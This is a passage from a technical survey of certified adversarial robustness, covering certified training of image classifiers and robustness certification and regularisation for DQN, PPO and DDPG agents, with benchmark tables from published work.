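At ε = 8/255, SortNet, a different kind of network that limits by design how fast its outputs can change, does better, certifying 40.39% of CIFAR-10 images. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) raised this to 41.78% by adding training images from a generative model. More data helps less and less, however. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks with such built-in limits, cites a CIFAR-10 measurement in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

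Better verifiers would not recover much of the lost accuracy. At ε = 8/255, the AD-CERT network withstands a strong set of attacks on 36.69% of images, and the verifier certifies 35.84%, so a perfect verifier would add less than one point. At 2/255, it would add at most 3.3 points. Most of the loss comes from the network itself, which misclassifies almost half of the clean images at 8/255.

Adversarial training produces accurate networks that are hard to certify. The teacher for ε = 8/255 classifies 73.55% of clean images correctly and withstands attacks on 41.99%, but the verifier certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. On 500 images per benchmark, De Palma certified between 0% and 1.2% for the CIFAR-10 teachers and 17.4% for the TinyImageNet teacher. Networks trained only on attacks can therefore sometimes be certified, but their certified accuracy is far lower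 than certified training achieves.

Gains in certified accuracy over IBP on CIFAR-10 have been much larger at ε = 2/255 than at 8/255. In 2021, IBP certified 52.85% of images at 2/255, 12 points below the current best, and 34.97% at 8/255, less than one point below the current best for ReLU networks. Kaulen and colleagues found that results from repeated training runs can have a standard deviation of up to 0.5 points, so much of the certified gain at 8/255 could be noise. Clean accuracy at 8/255 has improved more, from 48.94% to 53.69%.

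All these scores are probably somewhat too high, because researchers commonly choose their training settings using the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues chose settings using separate validation images on CIFAR-10, the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy was worse for nearly every network.

### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same network on handwritten digits with several relaxations and found that IBP worked better for training than CROWN, even though CROWN gives tighter bounds. Their tightness score measures how much each relaxation can certify on a fixed, normally trained network, and a higher score means a tighter relaxation.

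| Relaxation used in training | Tightness score | Certified accuracy at ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Fast-Lin | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

Training on hBox did three points worse than training on IBP, and the optimisation must be at fault. hBox is provably at least as tight as IBP on every network, so it can certify everything that IBP certifies on the best IBP-trained network. With a perfect optimiser, training on hBox could therefore never do worse than training on IBP.

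Jovanović and colleagues identify two properties that make the loss harder to minimise. The first is discontinuity, which arises in CROWN because its rule for the lower line switches the slope abruptly between 0 and 1. For example, if a ReLU's input interval runs from −0.1 to just under 0.1, the slope is 0 and so is the lower limit on the ReLU's output. If a tiny weight change moves the upper end just past 0.1, the slope becomes 1 and the lower limit drops to −0.1. Gradient descent cannot account for this jump, because the gradient describes only the loss on the near side of it. hBox and CROWN-IBP have similar jumps, whereas IBP's limits change continuously with the weights.

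The other property is sensitivity. Backward substitution multiplies the slopes of the lines together layer by layer, and the slopes depend on the weights of earlier layers. The loss can therefore curve sharply as the weights change, so a gradient is reliable only for very small steps. Fast-Lin has no jumps, so sensitivity is the remaining explanation for its poor result.

The explanation fits the table, but it is hard to test in isolation because when Jovanović and colleagues modified a relaxation to improve one property, they often made another worse. In their 2023 study of IBP, Mao and colleagues also found that the tightening they measured after IBP training does not occur with other relaxations.

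*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) averages the loss over random Gaussian perturbations to smooth out its jumps. One version needs no gradients, while another uses them and takes much less compute. With smoothing, tight relaxations beat the best earlier methods on the same network architecture in many settings. However, the leading ReLU results of 2026 come from methods that still use IBP but combine it with adversarial attacks to make the training objective less strict.

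The paradox also depends on ε and on tuning. After the search by Kaulen and colleagues, CROWN-IBP certified 60.94% of CIFAR-10 images at ε = 2/255, compared with 55.99% for IBP, and also had higher clean accuracy. At 8/255, IBP still certified slightly more images than CROWN-IBP (35.35% compared with 34.41%), and CROWN-IBP did best when training ended on almost pure IBP bounds.

### What relaxations cannot do in principle

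Theoretical limits might also explain the loss of accuracy, but each result depends on its assumptions. An earlier, encouraging theorem shows that IBP-certifiable networks can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired.

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, consider three evenly spaced points on a line with alternating labels, where each point's region reaches halfway to its neighbours. They prove that no ReLU network of any shape allows IBP to certify the correct label for every box strictly inside these regions. The difficulty is that one network must handle boxes arbitrarily close to the halfway points. If the regions stop a fixed distance short of those points, the approximation theorem implies that a suitable network exists.

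The other theorem covers fixed budgets, but only for networks with one hidden layer. It places points at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating labels, and allows perturbations of up to α, where α is at most 1. IBP cannot prove any such network robust on ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points, which is nine or more when α = 0.5. A robust network with one hidden layer does exist for these points, so the failure is caused by interval arithmetic.

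In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) ask which functions can be computed by a ReLU network for which the relaxation gives exact bounds. With IBP, even some convex, piecewise linear functions of one variable have no such network. Tighter relaxations allow more functions of one variable. For several variables, some convex, monotone, piecewise linear functions have no such network even under the tightest relaxations that treat each neuron separately. However, certification doesn't require exact bounds, as long as the lower bound on the margin is positive.

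In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best bounds available to a large family of verifiers that relax each neuron separately. These bounds barely narrowed the gap between the number of images that verifiers could certify and the number that attacks failed to break. The small policy from the previous section has the same kind of gap, since the best bound on its torque is 0.225 and the true maximum is 0.2.

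Verifiers can get past this barrier by splitting the problem, as branch and bound does, or by using stronger inequalities for single neurons, as *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) does. The barrier concerns networks that are already trained, so it doesn't limit how certifiable a new network could be.

None of these theorems predicts a particular accuracy on CIFAR-10, and none rules out a certifiable walking policy.

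### What carries over to MuJoCo policies

Network size should matter much less for MuJoCo, because the policies are far smaller than the seven-layer classifier that is standard in these benchmarks.

The schedule for ε is harder to apply to reinforcement learning because a policy collects its own data, and raising ε changes which states it visits. Reinforcement learning also has no labels for the correct class, and torques are continuous, so the margin loss needs a replacement.

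The loss of accuracy may well carry over to MuJoCo policies. Certified training tends to switch neurons off, since an inactive ReLU adds no width to the bounds. In the *CTBENCH* experiments on CIFAR-10, no certified method kept more neurons active at the larger ε than at the smaller one. A policy with 64 units per layer has few to spare. Tanh activations may reduce accuracy further. When De Palma replaced ReLU with tanh in the CC-Dist network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, clean accuracy fell from 81.55% to 72.38%.

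MuJoCo perturbation budgets are comparable to those used in image classification. CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of roughly 0.25, so a budget of 2/255 is about 0.03 standard deviations and 8/255 is about 0.13. MuJoCo training usually uses budgets of 0.05 to 0.2 standard deviations. The comparison is rough, because an image has thousands of inputs that the adversary can shift together, but it puts MuJoCo closer to the 8/255 setting, where certified classifiers lose the most accuracy.

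The task matters at least as much as the budget. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.1, AD-CERT certifies 98.53% of images, and its clean accuracy of 99.25% is only a quarter of a percentage point below ordinary training. Digits remain easy to tell apart after such a perturbation, but many CIFAR-10 photographs apparently do not, at least for these networks. How much certified training reduces a walking robot's performance will depend on whether good balance requires sharply different torques for observations within ε of each other.

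## Discrete actions: proving that the chosen action does not change

A DQN agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, much as an image classifier predicts the class with the highest logit. Small changes in the Q-values don't affect the agent's choice unless they change which action ranks first, so even fairly loose bounds on the Q-values can prove exactly which action the agent will take.

### From one certified action to a whole episode

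Suppose an agent playing Pong can move its paddle up or down. Bound propagation shows that, for every observation in B(s), Q(up) lies between 2.0 and 3.0 and Q(down) lies between 1.0 and 1.8. The lower bound on Q(up), 2.0, exceeds the upper bound on Q(down), 1.8, so the agent moves up whichever of these observations the adversary shows it.

If the interval for "down" reached 2.2, the two intervals would overlap and this test would fail, even if no single observation ever put "down" ahead. Zhang and colleagues use a tighter test that bounds the difference between the two scores directly, as certified classifiers do with their margins. Let a\* be the action that the agent chooses from the true observation. For every other action a, bound propagation finds a number uₐ such that

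Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a\*) ≤ uₐ for every ŝ in B(s)

If every uₐ is below zero, a\* is certified. The action certification rate is the share of an agent's actions during test episodes that are certified.

In a deterministic environment, an agent whose every action is certified earns the same return with or without the adversary. This follows by induction, because both runs start in the same state and each certified action gives them the same reward and the same next state.

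This proof needs no equations for the environment. A tester plays the episode once without an adversary and certifies the action at each observation. If the game has randomness that the adversary cannot influence, the argument still holds for any two runs with the same random draws, but the guarantee covers only the draws that the tester tried.

### CARRL: choosing the action with the best worst case

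A tester knows the true state, but a deployed agent receives only the observation ŝ. Because the true state lies within ε of ŝ, the agent can compute bounds over a box around ŝ. It must also act when no action is certified, and the failure to certify doesn't determine which action it should take.

Lütjens, Everett and How introduced CARRL (Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep RL) in 2019 to address this problem, and Everett, Lütjens and How extended it in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). CARRL uses a DQN trained in the usual way. At each step, it uses the Fast-Lin relaxation to compute a guaranteed lower bound on each action's Q-value over the box around ŝ, then takes the action with the highest lower bound.

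As an example, suppose a robot sees a pedestrian near its path and computes these values:

| Action | Q-value at the observed position | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| Turn | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

An ordinary DQN goes straight, but CARRL turns because going straight could be worth as little as 0.2 if the sensor's estimate of the pedestrian's position is slightly off. CARRL also bounds how much worse turning can be than the best action. No action can be worth more than 0.95 in the true state, and turning is worth at least 0.6, so the difference is at most 0.35.

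That certificate concerns the network's estimates of the return, which may be wrong. Everett and colleagues assume that training has found the correct Q-values. Even correct Q-values would give the expected return only if the agent sees accurately from the next step on, because the network learned them without an adversary. The certificate therefore provides little information about how the agent would perform against an adversary that interferes at every step.

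Everett and colleagues tested CARRL on three tasks. In the first, a simulated vehicle chose among 11 heading changes to avoid another moving agent, and the adversary could shift only that agent's two position coordinates. CARRL reduced collisions, and the average reward improved as the assumed budget rose to about 0.1. Above about 0.2, the reward fell sharply. With an assumed budget of 2.0, the vehicle drove away from the other agent and never reached its goal.

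On CartPole, an ordinary DQN with four units in each of its two hidden layers balanced the pole for the full 200 steps when its observations were unperturbed. An attack with ε = 0.075 on all four inputs cut the average to 105 steps. CARRL, with its robustness budget set to 0.1, restored the average to 200. The attack took a single gradient step and was designed to fool an ordinary DQN, so an attack designed against CARRL's rule might have done more damage.

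In the Pong experiment, the adversary could only move the ball down the screen, by up to seven pixels. CARRL tried each possible true position of the ball, which took at most a handful of network evaluations and gave the exact worst case without relaxation. The experiment therefore doesn't show that bound propagation works on inputs as large as the four stacked frames it used, which had 28,224 values.

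Computing the bounds took little time for these small networks. Choosing an action took 0.68 milliseconds with bounds and 0.24 without them on CartPole, and 1.85 and 0.30 milliseconds on collision avoidance. Everett and colleagues also replaced Fast-Lin with a slower linear program that gives tighter bounds. For budgets below 0.1, the two methods chose the same action on more than 99% of steps. CARRL's choice depends only on the ranking of the lower bounds, so bounds that are all too low by a similar amount can still lead to the same action.

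### Training a network that passes the test

CARRL uses a network that was not trained to be certifiable. In 2019, Fischer, Mirman and Vechev instead trained for certifiability with Robust Student-DQN (RS-DQN), which uses two networks. A Q-network learns the values of actions in the usual way, and a student network learns to imitate its choices. Imitation is a classification problem in which the Q-network's highest-valued action is the correct label, so Fischer and colleagues could train the student with existing certified losses for classifiers. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this separation allows extra constraints on the student without affecting the Q-values much.

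SA-DQN, the DQN version of the method that Zhang and colleagues built on the SA-MDP, uses a single network. It adds a penalty to the usual DQN loss at each state:

max{ max over ŝ ∈ B(s) and a ≠ a\* of [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a\*)], −c }

The inner maximum is the most by which any other action's score can exceed that of a\* within the box, and it is negative if a\* scores highest throughout. The penalty is a hinge loss, which falls as the margin in favor of a\* grows and stops falling once that margin is at least c everywhere in the box.

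Zhang and colleagues handled the inner maximum in two ways. One version searches for the worst ŝ with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes repeated gradient steps within the box. The other replaces the maximum with the bounds uₐ from linear relaxation, so it trains directly on the quantity later used for certification. Both versions trained for 6 million frames, with no penalty for the first 1.5 million, and ε rose gradually over the next 4 million. Training on one graphics card took about 15 hours for an ordinary DQN, 40 for the PGD version and 50 for the version with bounds.

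The table gives average returns at ε = 1/255. Each cell shows the return without an attack, then the return under attack. The ordinary DQN's RoadRunner figures come from Oikarinen and colleagues, who retested it, and the rest come from Zhang and colleagues.

| Game | Ordinary DQN | RS-DQN | SA-DQN, trained with PGD | SA-DQN, trained with bounds | Actions certified, SA-DQN with bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
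| Pong | 21.0 / −21.0 | 19.7 / 18.1 | 21.0 / 21.0 | 21.0 / 21.0 | 100% |
| Freeway | 34.0 / 0.0 | 32.9 / 32.5 | 33.9 / 23.7 | 30.0 / 30.0 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,308 / 56 | 239 / 191 | 1,245 / 1,006 | 1,235 / 1,232 | 98.4% |
| RoadRunner | 43,390 / 0 | 12,107 / 5,753 | 34,032 / 20,402 | 44,638 / 44,732 | 47.5% |

Pong scores run from −21 to 21, so the attack took an ordinary DQN from winning every point to losing every point. RS-DQN faced a weaker attack of four gradient steps, while the other agents faced ten. An attack of 50 steps did not noticeably lower the returns of the agents trained with bounds.

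Only training with bounds produced certificates. The certification rate was 0 on all four games for the ordinary DQN, for a DQN trained with attacks on half its frames, and for SA-DQN trained with PGD. Yet the PGD-trained SA-DQN won every point on Pong under attack, so a rate of 0 doesn't show that an agent is fragile, as is also true of adversarially trained image classifiers.

The attacks in these experiments were probably not the most harmful possible, because they were designed to change the agent's action whether or not the new action was worse. Oikarinen and colleagues noticed that attacks sometimes raised the return, presumably because the agent's original action was not the best one.

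A certificate also gives no guarantee against perturbations larger than the ε it was computed for. When Oikarinen and colleagues attacked the SA-DQN Pong agent with ε = 5/255, its average score fell to −19.75, although all its actions were certified at ε = 1/255.

A high certification rate also does not mean that the agent plays well, since a policy that ignores the screen would be certified at every step. One version of RADIAL, the bound-based training method of Oikarinen and colleagues, seems to have come close to this on Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road. All its actions were certified, and it scored 21.75 without an attack and at every attack strength up to 5/255. An ordinary DQN scores about 34 without an attack. SA-DQN also scored about four points lower than an ordinary DQN on Freeway.

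The constant c may account for part of SA-DQN's loss in performance. Oikarinen and colleagues report that SA-DQN sets c to 1, which requires the chosen action's Q-value to lead by 1 even in states where two actions are almost equally good. The network can meet this requirement only by pushing the Q-values apart, and on Freeway they found that it consistently overestimated the return. RADIAL instead scales the required lead to the actual difference between the actions' Q-values.

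### When some steps fail

The induction fails if even one step is uncertified. At that step, the adversary may be able to choose between two or more actions, each of which leads to a different continuation of the episode. A tester would have to follow every continuation to find the worst outcome. With n uncertified steps and m possible actions at each, there are up to mⁿ runs to check.

In an episode of 1,000 steps with two possible actions at each uncertified step, BankHeist's certification rate of 98.4% leaves 16 steps uncertified, which allows 65,536 different runs. RoadRunner's rate of 47.5% leaves 525 steps uncertified, which allows about 10¹⁵⁸. These figures assume that each branch has as many uncertified steps as the original run, but a branch may have more if it leads to unfamiliar states where the network is harder to certify.

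Oikarinen and colleagues call the lowest return among all these runs the Absolute Worst-Case Reward. If the policy and the environment are deterministic, the true worst-case return is at least this high, and it may be higher because loose bounds can include actions that no allowed perturbation would trigger. Searching the whole tree is rarely practical, but CROP, a later method based on random noise, can obtain guarantees from a more selective search.

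Greedy Worst-Case Reward (GWC) follows one path through the tree. Suppose the Q-values of three actions are bounded by [2.0, 3.0] for "up", [1.5, 2.4] for "stay" and [0.5, 1.8] for "down". GWC rules out "down" because its upper bound, 1.8, is below the lower bound of "up", 2.0, so it can never have the highest Q-value. Of the remaining actions, GWC takes the one with the lowest Q-value at the true observation, say "stay". It then runs the game forward one step and repeats the calculation. Its running time grows only linearly with the length of the episode.

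The greedy choice can miss the worst outcome. An action that looks only slightly bad now may lead to a state where the adversary has much more power, and Q-values learned without an adversary do not reflect that danger. In such cases, GWC is too high. It can also be too low because, like the absolute version, it may include actions that the adversary could not cause. GWC therefore does not prove a lower bound on the return or show that an attack exists. It is a proven lower bound only when a single action remains at every step, in which case it equals the clean return.

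Oikarinen and colleagues checked the approximation by searching the full tree for a very short task, earning the first point on Freeway within 80 frames. GWC matched the full search at three of the five budgets tested. At the other two, it overestimated the worst-case reward in 3 of 40 episodes. This is encouraging, but errors have far more chances to accumulate in a full game, where the tree is too large to search for comparison.

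The next table shows that GWC, attacks and certification rates can lead to different conclusions about robustness. All figures are for ε = 1/255 and come from Oikarinen and colleagues, who report a higher certification rate for SA-DQN on RoadRunner than Zhang and colleagues did. A3C is another reinforcement learning algorithm, which trains a network to output a probability for each action.

| Agent | Game | Return under attack | GWC | Actions certified |
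|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3C, ordinary training | Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 | 0% |
| RADIAL-DQN | Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 89.4% |
| SA-DQN | Freeway | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100% |
| RADIAL-DQN | Freeway | 33.4 | 33.3 | 99.8% |
| SA-DQN | RoadRunner | 44,300 | 0 | 60.2% |
| RADIAL-DQN | RoadRunner | 44,445 | 45,770 | 99.4% |

The most striking case is SA-DQN on RoadRunner. The attack barely affected it, but its GWC is 0, so its true worst-case return could be almost anywhere between 0 and its return under attack. The problem is extreme for the A3C agent on Pong, where the bounds rule out too few actions to be useful and GWC is the lowest possible score regardless of how robust the agent is.

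On Freeway, RADIAL-DQN has a slightly lower certification rate than SA-DQN but a better GWC. Uncertified steps may barely lower an agent's score if the alternative actions at those steps are nearly as good. But only SA-DQN's result is proven, and its guaranteed score is about three points below RADIAL-DQN's estimate.

### Why the argument fails for torques

Researchers still use this approach for discrete decisions. *DRL-Based Robust Multi-Timescale Anti-Jamming Approaches under State Uncertainty* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a simulated radio link that has to avoid jammers while its sensors measure the jammers' power inaccurately. Three networks choose the channel, the transmission power and the modulation (how the signal encodes data). They take 5, 2 and 3 inputs respectively, and each has three hidden layers of 32 units. Zhao and colleagues compute the range of each Q-value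 with IBP and penalise any overlap between the best action's range and those of the other actions. In their simulations, performance stayed completely stable within the assumed sensing error, while the performance of a version trained on PGD attacks fluctuated somewhat.

This kind of proof does not work for Hopper because its actions are torques. A policy that picks the highest-scoring of several actions makes the same choice across whole regions of observations, but a network that outputs a torque usually changes its output when the observation changes even slightly.

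The small policy used earlier to illustrate bound propagation outputs a torque of 0 at the observation (0.1, 0). If the adversary raises the second coordinate by 0.001, the torque becomes 0.002, so no verifier, however precise, could certify that the torque stays the same. The action does stay fixed under small perturbations when the network outputs more torque than the motor can deliver and the simulator cuts the output back to the limit. However, the induction would require this to happen at every joint and every step.

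Rounding each torque to one of a few levels would restore regions of observations where the action stays constant. Certification would still fail for observations near a boundary between two levels, and a Humanoid policy sets 17 torques at each of up to 1,000 steps. Even if all 17 torques were certified at 99.9% of steps, a full episode would contain one failed step on average.

Training losses that separate the scores of different actions have no direct equivalent for torques either. As Oikarinen and colleagues explain, a network for continuous control does not output a score for each possible action, so there are no score intervals to separate.

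Each altered torque also changes the next state, so certificates computed along the clean run no longer apply to the attacked one. A proof about the return would have to bound how far the two runs can diverge and how much reward the agent can lose as a result. Zhang and colleagues considered this too hard for all but the simplest environments, such as an inverted pendulum, and instead limited how far the adversary can move each action.

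## Continuous actions: penalising how far the action can move

An adversary can nearly always change a torque at least slightly, so Zhang and colleagues try to limit the size of the change. To the usual training loss, they add a penalty that grows with how far the adversary can move the action at each visited state. SA-PPO adds this penalty to PPO, and SA-DDPG adds it to DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), whose policy outputs a single action instead of a distribution.

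A theorem links the penalty to the return by limiting how much an agent can lose over a whole episode if its behaviour changes only a little at every step. But those changes have to be so small that the theorem guarantees nothing for the agents that Zhang and colleagues trained.

### From one action to the return

The theorem measures a change in behaviour by total variation distance. For two distributions p and q over actions,

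D_TV(p, q) = ½ Σₐ |p(a) − q(a)|

with an integral in place of the sum when actions are continuous. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same action. If a driver brakes with probability 0.7 after seeing the true state and 0.6 after seeing a false one, and otherwise accelerates, the distance is 0.1. Some authors omit the factor ½, which doubles every value.

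Let V(s) be the agent's discounted return from state s without an adversary, Ṽ(s) its return under the strongest adversary, and M the largest absolute reward for a single step. Theorem 5 of the SA-MDP paper states that

max over s of [V(s) − Ṽ(s)] ≤ α × max over s and ŝ ∈ B(s) of D_TV(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ))

Zhang and colleagues gave the constant as α = 2M[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²], which is slightly too small. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, traced the error to a missing factor of 1/(1 − γ) in one of the two terms of the proof. The corrected constant is

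α = 2M/(1 − γ)²

At γ = 0.99, the correction raises α by only 1%, from 19,802M to 20,000M.

A short argument explains the corrected constant. Suppose that the total variation distance is at most δ at every state. Start an attacked agent and an unattacked agent in the same state and run them side by side. It is possible to match their random draws so that, as long as they are still in the same state, they choose different actions with probability at most δ per step. After t steps, the chance that they have ever chosen differently is at most tδ. Once they have, each later reward can differ by up to 2M. The expected discounted loss is therefore at most

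2Mδ(1 + 2γ + 3γ² + …) = 2Mδ/(1 − γ)²

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from adding up rewards over time, and the other from the growing chance that the two runs have separated.

### How small the change has to be

If rewards are never negative, the return from any state is at most M/(1 − γ), which is 100M at γ = 0.99, so no agent can lose more than 100M. The theorem bounds the loss at 20,000Mδ, which is less than 100M only if δ is below 0.005.

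For a PPO policy with one torque, the adversary shifts the mean of a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ. If it shifts the mean by d, the total variation distance is

D_TV = 2Φ(d/2σ) − 1 ≈ d/(σ√(2π))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. Setting this to 0.005 gives d ≈ 0.0125σ. The theorem is informative only if no allowed perturbation can shift the mean torque by more than about 1.25% of the standard deviation of the agent's own random noise. With several torques of equal σ, d is the Euclidean length of the combined shift. If the adversary spreads that shift evenly over Humanoid's 17 torques, each can move by only 0.3% of σ.

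Zhang and colleagues leave out the ½ here after using it in Theorem 5, so their distance is twice as large for the same shift. The slip doesn't affect training, because a tunable weight multiplies the penalty, but mixing the two conventions would halve the permitted shift.

The limit on δ depends on the assumptions. If no reward is negative, two rewards can differ by at most M rather than 2M, which doubles the limit to 0.01. However, MuJoCo scores are usually undiscounted sums over up to 1,000 steps. Repeating the side-by-side argument without discounting, and with the original factor of 2M, lowers the limit to about 0.001.

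A better proof could not improve the bound much without assuming more about the environment, because the theorem has to cover tasks with a fatal action as well as Hopper. In such a task, an unattacked agent might never take the fatal action and earn 1 point per step, while an attacked agent takes it with probability δ at each step and earns nothing from then on. The attack would reduce the discounted return from 100 to about 67 at δ = 0.005, and to 16 at δ = 0.05.

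Total variation also ignores how far apart two actions are. A policy that always outputs a torque of 0.50 is at distance 1 both from one that always outputs 0.51 and from one that always outputs −0.50. The first change would hardly affect a walking robot, but the second might make it fall over. Any proof that uses this difference needs information about how the robot's motion and reward respond to small changes in torque, which Theorem 5 does not contain.

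### The SA-PPO and SA-DDPG penalties

Total variation distance is awkward to compute for most distributions, so SA-PPO instead penalises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ. Pinsker's inequality gives D_TV ≤ √(KL/2), so a small KL divergence implies a small total variation distance.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the standard deviation σᵢ of each torque is the same in every state. The KL divergence then depends only on the means μᵢ, and the penalty is

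½ Σₛ max over ŝ ∈ B(s) of Σᵢ (μᵢ(ŝ) − μᵢ(s))²/σᵢ²

where the outer sum runs over the states that the agent visited. For example, if an agent has one torque with σ = 0.5 and the adversary can move its mean by 0.1, the penalty at that state is ½ × 0.2² = 0.02. Pinsker's inequality gives a total variation distance of at most 0.1, and the exact value is 0.08. Either is far above 0.005.

DDPG needs an extra step because its policy has no randomness, and the total variation distance between two different fixed actions is always 1. Zhang and colleagues imagine adding Gaussian noise to the action, which makes the distance roughly proportional to d/σ. They therefore penalise

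Σₛ max over ŝ ∈ B(s) of ‖π(ŝ) − π(s)‖₂

without adding any noise to the penalty calculation. Strictly speaking, the theorem would apply only to the noisy version of the policy.

The penalties differ from the theorem in two other ways. First, the theorem requires the largest change over all states, including those the agent has never visited, whereas the penalties add up changes over sampled states. Andam and colleagues narrow this gap by proving a version of the theorem that uses an average over the states the unattacked agent visits, which a tester can estimate from samples. Second, the penalties replace the constant α with a weight κ. For SA-PPO, Zhang and colleagues tried six values of κ between 0.003 and 1. Andam and colleagues explain that researchers generally leave constants like α out of training because they are large enough to overwhelm the ordinary objective. A policy that ignored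 its observations would make the penalty zero, and with a weight of 20,000M, training might well produce something close to that.

### Two ways to estimate the worst observation

Both penalties contain a maximum over the box B(s). Ordinary gradient ascent started at the true observation cannot find it, because the action has not moved at ŝ = s, so the squared distance is at its minimum and its gradient is zero.

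The small two-input policy from the section on bound propagation has this problem. Near the observation (0.1, 0), its torque is 2x₂, so the squared change in torque is 4x₂², which has zero gradient at x₂ = 0. Starting with x₂ slightly away from zero solves the problem, because gradient ascent then moves x₂ to the edge of the box, where the torque has changed by 0.2.

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) estimates the displacement by taking gradient steps with random noise added to each. If a step takes the observation outside the box, SGLD moves it back in. Zhang and colleagues used 10 steps per observation for SA-PPO and 5 for SA-DDPG. SGLD is a kind of attack, so it may miss the worst observation and underestimate the penalty.

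The other solver uses CROWN-IBP, through the auto_LiRPA library, to compute an upper bound on how far the action can move. For the small policy, the bound is 0.25, while the true maximum is 0.2. If σ were 0.5, SGLD would find a penalty of up to 0.08, and the bound would give 0.125.

Neither solver takes very much compute here. MuJoCo policies are small, and in many tasks simulating the robot takes longer than updating the network. As in image classification, ε starts at zero. SA-PPO raises it linearly over the first three quarters of training. SA-DDPG trains without the penalty for a million steps, raises ε over the next half million, and holds it constant for the final half million.

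### Results under the attacks of 2020

Zhang and colleagues tested each PPO agent with random perturbations and four deliberate attacks:

- The critic attack uses the network that estimates returns during training. For PPO, it looks for an observation that resembles a bad state, which does not necessarily make the agent take a bad action in the state it is really in.
- The maximal action difference (MAD) attack moves the action distribution as far as possible, so it maximises the same quantity that SA-PPO penalises.
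- The Robust Sarsa (RS) attack learns its own estimate of Q(s, a) for the finished policy, then looks for an observation that leads to an action of low value.
- The last attack combines RS and MAD.

The table gives average returns over 50 episodes, without an attack and then under whichever attack did the most damage.

| Task | ε | Ordinary PPO | PPO attacked on half of training steps | SA-PPO with SGLD | SA-PPO with bounds |
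|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,168 / 734 | 174 / 42 | 3,523 / 1,403 | 3,704 / 1,224 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,620 / 914 | −11 / −12 | 4,912 / 2,468 | 4,487 / 2,076 |
| Humanoid | 0.075 | 5,271 / 884 | 234 / 98 | 6,624 / 6,074 | 6,401 / 4,690 |

Both versions of SA-PPO were much more robust than ordinary PPO, and the penalty reduced clean return only slightly or not at all. On Humanoid, it raised clean return by more than 1,100 points. Zhang and colleagues trained at least 15 agents of each kind, and SA-PPO consistently did better. They had also retuned ordinary PPO for Humanoid, because their initial settings gave it a return of only about 2,000.

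SGLD, which provides no bounds, gave the higher return under attack on all three tasks, possibly because training on loose bounds restricts the policy more than necessary. But the ranking could have been different with other agents, since the table shows one agent per method, and on Humanoid the attacked returns varied from episode to episode with a standard deviation of over 1,100.

The results don't suggest that robustness gets harder as observations get larger. Humanoid has 376 observation dimensions in this version and Hopper has 11, and both tasks use the same ε. Under the strongest attack, SA-PPO with bounds kept 73% of its clean return on Humanoid and 33% on Hopper. SA-PPO with SGLD kept 92% and 40%.

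Attacking PPO during training severely hurt its performance on Walker2d and Humanoid, as it had on Hopper. When the attack ran on every training step, the clean returns were −113 on Walker2d and 141 on Humanoid. These agents could barely do the tasks even without an attack, so their robustness hardly matters.

The DDPG results for adversarial training are more complicated. InvertedPendulum, where a cart balances a pole, and Reacher, where a two-jointed arm reaches for a target, are simpler than the walking tasks. Zhang and colleagues trained 11 agents for each entry and reported the one with the median return under attack.

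| Task | ε | Ordinary DDPG | DDPG attacked on half of training steps | SA-DDPG with SGLD | SA-DDPG with bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 0.3 | 1,000 / 92 | 1,000 / 39 | 1,000 / 423 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Reacher | 1.5 | −4.4 / −27.9 | −5.2 / −25.8 | −5.4 / −12.1 | −5.2 / −12.4 |
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,302 / 606 | 2,694 / 41 | 3,068 / 1,609 | 3,128 / 1,202 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 1,870 / 790 | 1,818 / 837 | 3,318 / 1,210 | 4,540 / 1,986 |
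| Ant | 0.2 | 1,487 / 142 | 1,522 / 31 | 2,186 / 2,007 | 2,254 / 1,820 |

Here, attacking half of the training steps left the clean return mostly intact but failed to make the agents robust. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) blame the early attacks, which followed a critic's gradient and were usually too weak to prepare an agent for stronger ones. That explanation fits DDPG but doesn't explain why PPO lost the ability to walk, since a weak attack should be easier to tolerate than a strong one.

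All these returns depend on how strong the attacks were. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version of the RS attack without its robustness term. On Humanoid, it cut ordinary PPO's return to 716, below the 884 in the table, but on Hopper it was much weaker than the original attack, leaving a return of 2,757 instead of 779. Nobody could have known in advance which version would be stronger. In their 2021 paper, they used reinforcement learning to train an adversary that lowered the rewards of SA-PPO agents further, so the figures in both tables are outdated and are a poor guide to the true worst case.

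### What the certificates prove

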